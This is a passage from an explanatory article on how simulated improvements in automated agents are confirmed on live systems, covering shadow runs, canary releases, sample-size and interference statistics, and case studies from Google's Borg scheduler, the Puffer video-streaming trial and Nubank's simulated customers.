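A recording can't show how users would respond to a new agent. Deployment Simulation generates a single reply, so the conversation ends before the user reacts. An agent that asks more questions might solve more problems or drive customers away, and the forecast would include neither effect. Similarly, the Bing experiment could estimate the clicks on a page but not whether people would stop using a search engine that showed them more ads. The study recommends also tracking other measures, such as people's ratings of ad relevance.

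Rare events may also be missing. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Oversampling helps only with situations that the recording contains.

Use also changes over time. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Newer recordings should reduce the problem, but even yesterday's traffic leaves out requests that people have stopped making because the current system handles them badly.

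## How is a simulated gain confirmed on the live system?

Since a recording leaves out users' reactions, only a live test can confirm a gain. Teams usually hand over control in stages. The candidate first watches without acting, then handles a small share of the traffic, then competes with the incumbent in a randomized trial. After it takes over, the team can keep the incumbent running in a few places to check that the gain lasts.

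### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the candidate receives live inputs and chooses its actions, but the system carries out only the incumbent's. Users never see the candidate's mistakes, so a team can test it on all traffic. The run reveals crashes on unexpected inputs, slow decisions, excessive memory use and actions that the live system wouldn't accept. It also immediately reveals whether the clone gave the candidate information that the live system doesn't provide.

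A shadow run can't show the results of the candidate's own actions. Once a shadow shopping agent picks a different product than the incumbent does, the rest of the session is a poor test of the agent, as in trace replay. The team can still count the hits a shadow eviction policy would have had, but can't measure how its evictions would change how long queries wait.

The team also has to block every action that would change something, such as sending an email or placing an order. Even a shadow agent's harmless actions, such as looking up prices, add to the load on the live service.

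### Canary releases

A canary release gives the candidate real control over a small part of the live system for a limited time, while the incumbent runs the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is only 1%. The fault is hard to see in the overall figures, so the team has to measure errors separately for each version.

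The team also needs a rule for when to revert, preferably set before the release. For example, the team might restore the incumbent if the candidate's failure rate is more than one percentage point higher over 1,000 requests. Google recommends using no more than about a dozen measures, chosen to reflect problems that users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. A rule that is too strict causes false alarms, and operators may start to ignore it.

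The timing of a canary test also matters, because many performance problems appear only under heavy load. An eviction policy that makes queries wait for each other could pass a canary test at night and fail the next morning. Google also advises running one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can affect each other's results.

Canary releases are good at detecting large failures. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a canary phase of a few hours to a day that can reveal a fivefold increase in crashes or a delay of 200 milliseconds. The phase has too few users to detect subtle changes. In Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. A canary will probably still miss a rare fault, because its sample is small.

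Reverting to the old agent doesn't undo what the new one did. For example, a company can't easily take back a refund or an email. If the agent can take such actions, a team might require a person to approve them until the canary phase is over.

### How many trials a small gain needs

To measure a gain, the team randomly assigns units, such as users or machines, to the candidate or the incumbent and compares the average results. Let σ be the standard deviation of results between units and δ the gain the team wants to detect. A common rule for the number of units in each group is

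n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

With n units in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). The gain δ must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level. Solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which the rule rounds up to 16σ²/δ².

Suppose a new scheduling rule increases the work each machine completes by 0.7%, and the standard deviation between machines is 10%. The team needs 16 × 10² / 0.7², or about 3,300, machines in each group.

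| Gain to detect | Units in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64 |
| 2% | 400 |
| 0.7% | About 3,300 |
| 0.35% | About 13,000 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of units needed to detect it, so a canary deployment can reveal a severe failure in an hour, while confirming a small improvement may take months. Combining live trials with simulated ones can reduce the number of live units needed if the clone predicts live results well.

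Equal groups require the fewest units in total. If the candidate gets only 5% of the units, confirming the 0.7% gain takes about 1,700 units with the candidate and 32,000 with the incumbent, five times the total for equal groups.

### When the groups affect each other

The rule assumes that units are independent, but agents often share machines or users. Results from the same user or machine tend to be similar, so each additional result adds less information. If each user or machine contributes m results with a correlation of ρ between them, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many results. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so the team needs about 9,600 requests in each group instead of 3,300. An analysis that treats every request as independent would overstate how certain the gain is.

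A larger sample doesn't help if one group changes the other's results. Suppose ten data transfers share a connection of 100 megabits per second, and each gets 10. A team switches five of them to a more aggressive program, and those five now get 12 each while the other five get 8. The trial shows a gain of 50%, but if all ten used the new program, each would get 10 again.

Interference can also hide a real gain. If an evolved eviction policy reduces disk reads, queries using the old policy on the same disk speed up too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

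*LAVA* (2024) describes how Google dealt with this problem when testing new rules for Borg, the system that assigns work to machines in its data centers. The rules were designed by hand, not evolved. One of them, NILAS, groups virtual machines that will probably finish at about the same time, so that physical machines become empty. Engineers first split the machines in a pool into two halves and applied NILAS to one half. But a rule could appear to empty its own half by pushing work onto the other, so the engineers also applied NILAS to entire pools, partly to check that the split had not distorted the results.

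Assigning whole clusters to each agent avoids most interference, as long as the clusters don't share work. But each cluster then counts as one observation, so detecting a 0.7% gain takes about 130 clusters in each group, even if cluster averages have a standard deviation of only 2%.

If there is only one system, the team can run the candidate in some randomly chosen hours and the incumbent in the others. This suits programs whose effects end quickly, such as one that sends each request to a server. But with a standard deviation of 10% between hours, the 0.7% gain would take about nine months to confirm. Comparing the same hour on different days could reduce the variation.

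Alternating works badly when an agent's effects last a long time. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) reports that virtual machines that run for more than 30 days account for 18% of the resources used. If Borg changed its scheduling rule every hour, most machines would always hold work that the other rule had placed. For an eviction policy, ignoring the first few minutes after each switch may be enough, while the memory fills with pages the new policy keeps.

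### Stopping at the first good result

The sample-size rule also assumes that the team analyzes the results once, at the end. If the candidate and the incumbent perform equally well, a single test at the 5% level gives a significant result 5% of the time. A team that checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result will get one about 19% of the time, and half of those false results will favor the candidate.

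Early stopping also exaggerates real gains. In the scheduling example, the difference must exceed about 0.5% to be significant with 3,300 machines in each group, but about 1.5% at an early check with only 330. A true gain of 0.7% would pass the early check about 14% of the time, and every team that stopped there would report a gain at least twice the real one.

The simplest solution is to choose the sample size in advance and wait until the trial reaches it. A team that wants to check more often can require stronger evidence each time. With five equally spaced checks, requiring a difference of about 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. An estimate from a trial that stopped early still tends to be too high, so a further test is useful if the size of the gain matters. Stopping early because of harm is less risky, since a false alarm only delays the release.

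Testing many candidates separately on the live system brings back the optimizer's curse. Among 40 that are no better than the incumbent, on average one will appear significantly better by chance.

### Keeping a control group after release

A gain can fade after release as the workload changes, users adapt or engineers update other parts of the system. To measure the gain over time, the team can keep the incumbent running for a small, randomly chosen group of users or machines and compare its results with the new agent's. Comparing the new agent's results with last year's results would mix its effect with everything else that changed.

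Holding back 5% as a control group loses only a twentieth of the gain. The control group has to receive the same unrelated updates as everyone else, or the comparison will gradually measure those updates too. Interference can also be a problem, as in any other live test. If the new agent changes the prices everyone pays, for instance, the control group no longer shows what would have happened without the agent.

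### Google's data-center schedulers

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a prominent example of an evolved program that moved from a simulator into a large live system. It addresses a problem called stranding, in which a machine runs out of one resource, such as memory, and can't use the processing power it has left. *AlphaEvolve* gives the evolved rule, which scores each machine that could run a new job:

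score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the processing power the job needs divided by the amount free on the machine, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg tends to choose the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other goals. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free scores −3, while one with 8 cores and 128 GB free scores about −4.9. The first machine scores higher because the job would use half of its free cores and half of its free memory. On the second machine, the job would leave 112 GB of memory free but only 4 cores to use it.

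The search started from Google's existing rule and scored candidates in a simulator of its data centers, based on past workloads and capacity. The developers then tested the evolved rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, so Google deployed it across its fleet. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, which limits the harm a bad rule could do.

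According to *AlphaEvolve*, measurements across the fleet confirmed the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the rule had been in use for over a year. This is good evidence that a simulated gain can carry over to a very large live system.

The paper's account of the scheduler omits most of the information needed to judge the simulator's accuracy. It doesn't give the gain predicted in simulation or a confidence interval for the 0.7%. It doesn't explain how Google estimated what would have happened under the old rule, or whether any machines kept using it. The live gain could count as confirmation that the new rule was better whether the simulator had predicted 0.7% or twice that.

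*LAVA* gives more detail about testing in the same scheduling system. Its simulator runs Borg's actual scheduling code on recorded workloads, and its figures for processor use were within 1.59% of the real ones on average. In simulations of 24 pools, NILAS increased the share of empty machines by an average of 6.1 percentage points. The table shows the live pilots. C2 and E2 are two families of virtual machine.

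| Pool | Where NILAS ran | Increase in empty machines (points) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2, first | Half of the machines | 2.3 | p = 0.01 |
| C2, second | Half of the machines | 2.7 | p < 0.01 |
| C2, third | Half of the machines | 9.2 | p < 0.01 |
| C2, fourth | Whole pool | 4.9 | 95% interval 0.54 to 9.2 |
| E2 | Whole pool | 6.1 | 95% interval 1.9 to 10.0 |

For the whole-pool pilots, the engineers used earlier data to predict what would have happened without NILAS. This approach relies on the prediction being right, which is why Google's guidance on canaries warns that before-and-after comparisons are risky. The results are more convincing because they agree with the half-pool tests.

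After NILAS was deployed on all machines for one family, the share of empty machines rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers consider this a confirmation of their simulations. The rise is about a third smaller than the simulated average of 6.1 points, although the two figures may cover different pools and months. The live system clearly improved as well, but the size of the gain varied a lot between pools.

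That variation also limits what Google can learn about further improvements. A more complex rule, also called LAVA, beat NILAS by another 0.4 points, which Worah and Maas present only as a simulated result. The interval from the fourth C2 pool extends more than 4 points on either side of the estimate, so a similar pilot could not confirm a gain of 0.4 points.

### The Puffer trial

Google's rules were better in both environments, but a live trial can also overturn a simulated ranking. The video site Puffer, whose recordings Alomar and colleagues later used to test CausalSim, ran an eight-month live trial in 2019. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) compared five programs that choose the quality of each chunk of video. BBA is a simple rule based on how much video the player has in reserve. MPC-HM and RobustMPC-HM predict the network speed and plan ahead. Pensieve is a neural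 network that learned in a simulator, and Fugu plans ahead using predictions from a network trained on Puffer's own live data.

Viewers didn't know which program Puffer had randomly assigned to their visit. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams totaling 13.1 years of video.

| Program | Time stalled | Picture quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
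| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

The researchers also tested the programs in an emulator, which ran the real video player over connections limited to recorded speeds. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled the least and MPC-HM had the best picture. On the live site, neither clearly beat BBA, the simplest program. Pensieve had a worse picture than BBA, and MPC-HM had a slightly better one but stalled more.

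Even with at least 2.5 years of video for each program, the 95% confidence intervals for stalling extended 13% to 21% on either side of the estimate. The intervals may be slightly too narrow, because the researchers drew streams individually when calculating them, although one visit could include several streams with the same program. The difference between Pensieve and BBA, 0.17% against 0.19%, is therefore too small to be reliable. Only 4% of streams stalled, so a few bad connections have a large effect on the averages. Yan and colleagues point out that earlier studies claimed gains of about 3% to 25%, using recorded speeds or live tests that lasted hours or days.

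A version of Fugu trained in the emulator did far worse on the live site than any of the other programs, which is strong evidence that the training environment mattered. Retraining Pensieve on more realistic speeds, recorded at Puffer, improved its results in another live trial, but it was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Recorded speeds leave out changing delays, competing traffic and the effect of a chunk's size on its speed. Pensieve was also at a disadvantage because it aimed for a high data rate, while the trial measured picture quality directly.

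Puffer also tested whether an agent's gain fades. The researchers normally retrained Fugu every day, but versions up to 11 months old did just as well in a randomized comparison. The result may not apply to services whose users or networks change faster.

### Simulated customers at Nubank

Live tests are especially slow for customer-service agents because few customers fill in feedback forms. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, so uses simulated customers to decide which changes to test on real ones. The evidence for this approach comes from Nubank itself.

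*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation of customers asking about card deliveries. A random generator gives each simulated customer a name, city, problem and tone. Language models play the customers and simulate the agent's tools. To see how much scores vary by chance, the researchers ran the same agent six times and calculated the standard deviation of its scores. With only six runs, that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

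Rajpal and Gupta's 2026 talk *Simulation-Maxxing* reports that simulation made Nubank's agent release cycle 20 times faster and that quality scores from simulated and real conversations are highly correlated. The talk doesn't give the baseline for the speedup or the size of the correlation. It also doesn't compare any candidate's simulated gain with its live gain, so outsiders can't tell how often the screening picks the right candidate. It does report that Nubank caught one harmful change before it reached customers.

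*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Moneda and Alcobaça, 2026) reports that the company's card-delivery agent raised a customer-satisfaction score by 37 percentage points in a large randomized live test. This is strong evidence that the agent improved, but the team had also changed the agent's prompts, the information it was given and the AI judges that scored it, so the result doesn't show how much simulation contributed.

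A gain that large is easy to detect. If individual satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 80 points, the sample-size rule requires only about 75 responses in each group. Detecting a later improvement of 3 points would require more than 11,000 per group, which is why screening in simulation is appealing. The score can also rise without the agent improving, for example if it passes more customers to human staff, so Rajpal and Gupta recommend tracking the share of requests that the agent resolves alone.

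Nubank has used the same method to choose between language models. It screened 12 versions of its agents with open-source models in simulation, which it says saved six weeks of live experiments. At the time of the talk, Nubank was still running live tests to see whether the selected models matched the more expensive ones.
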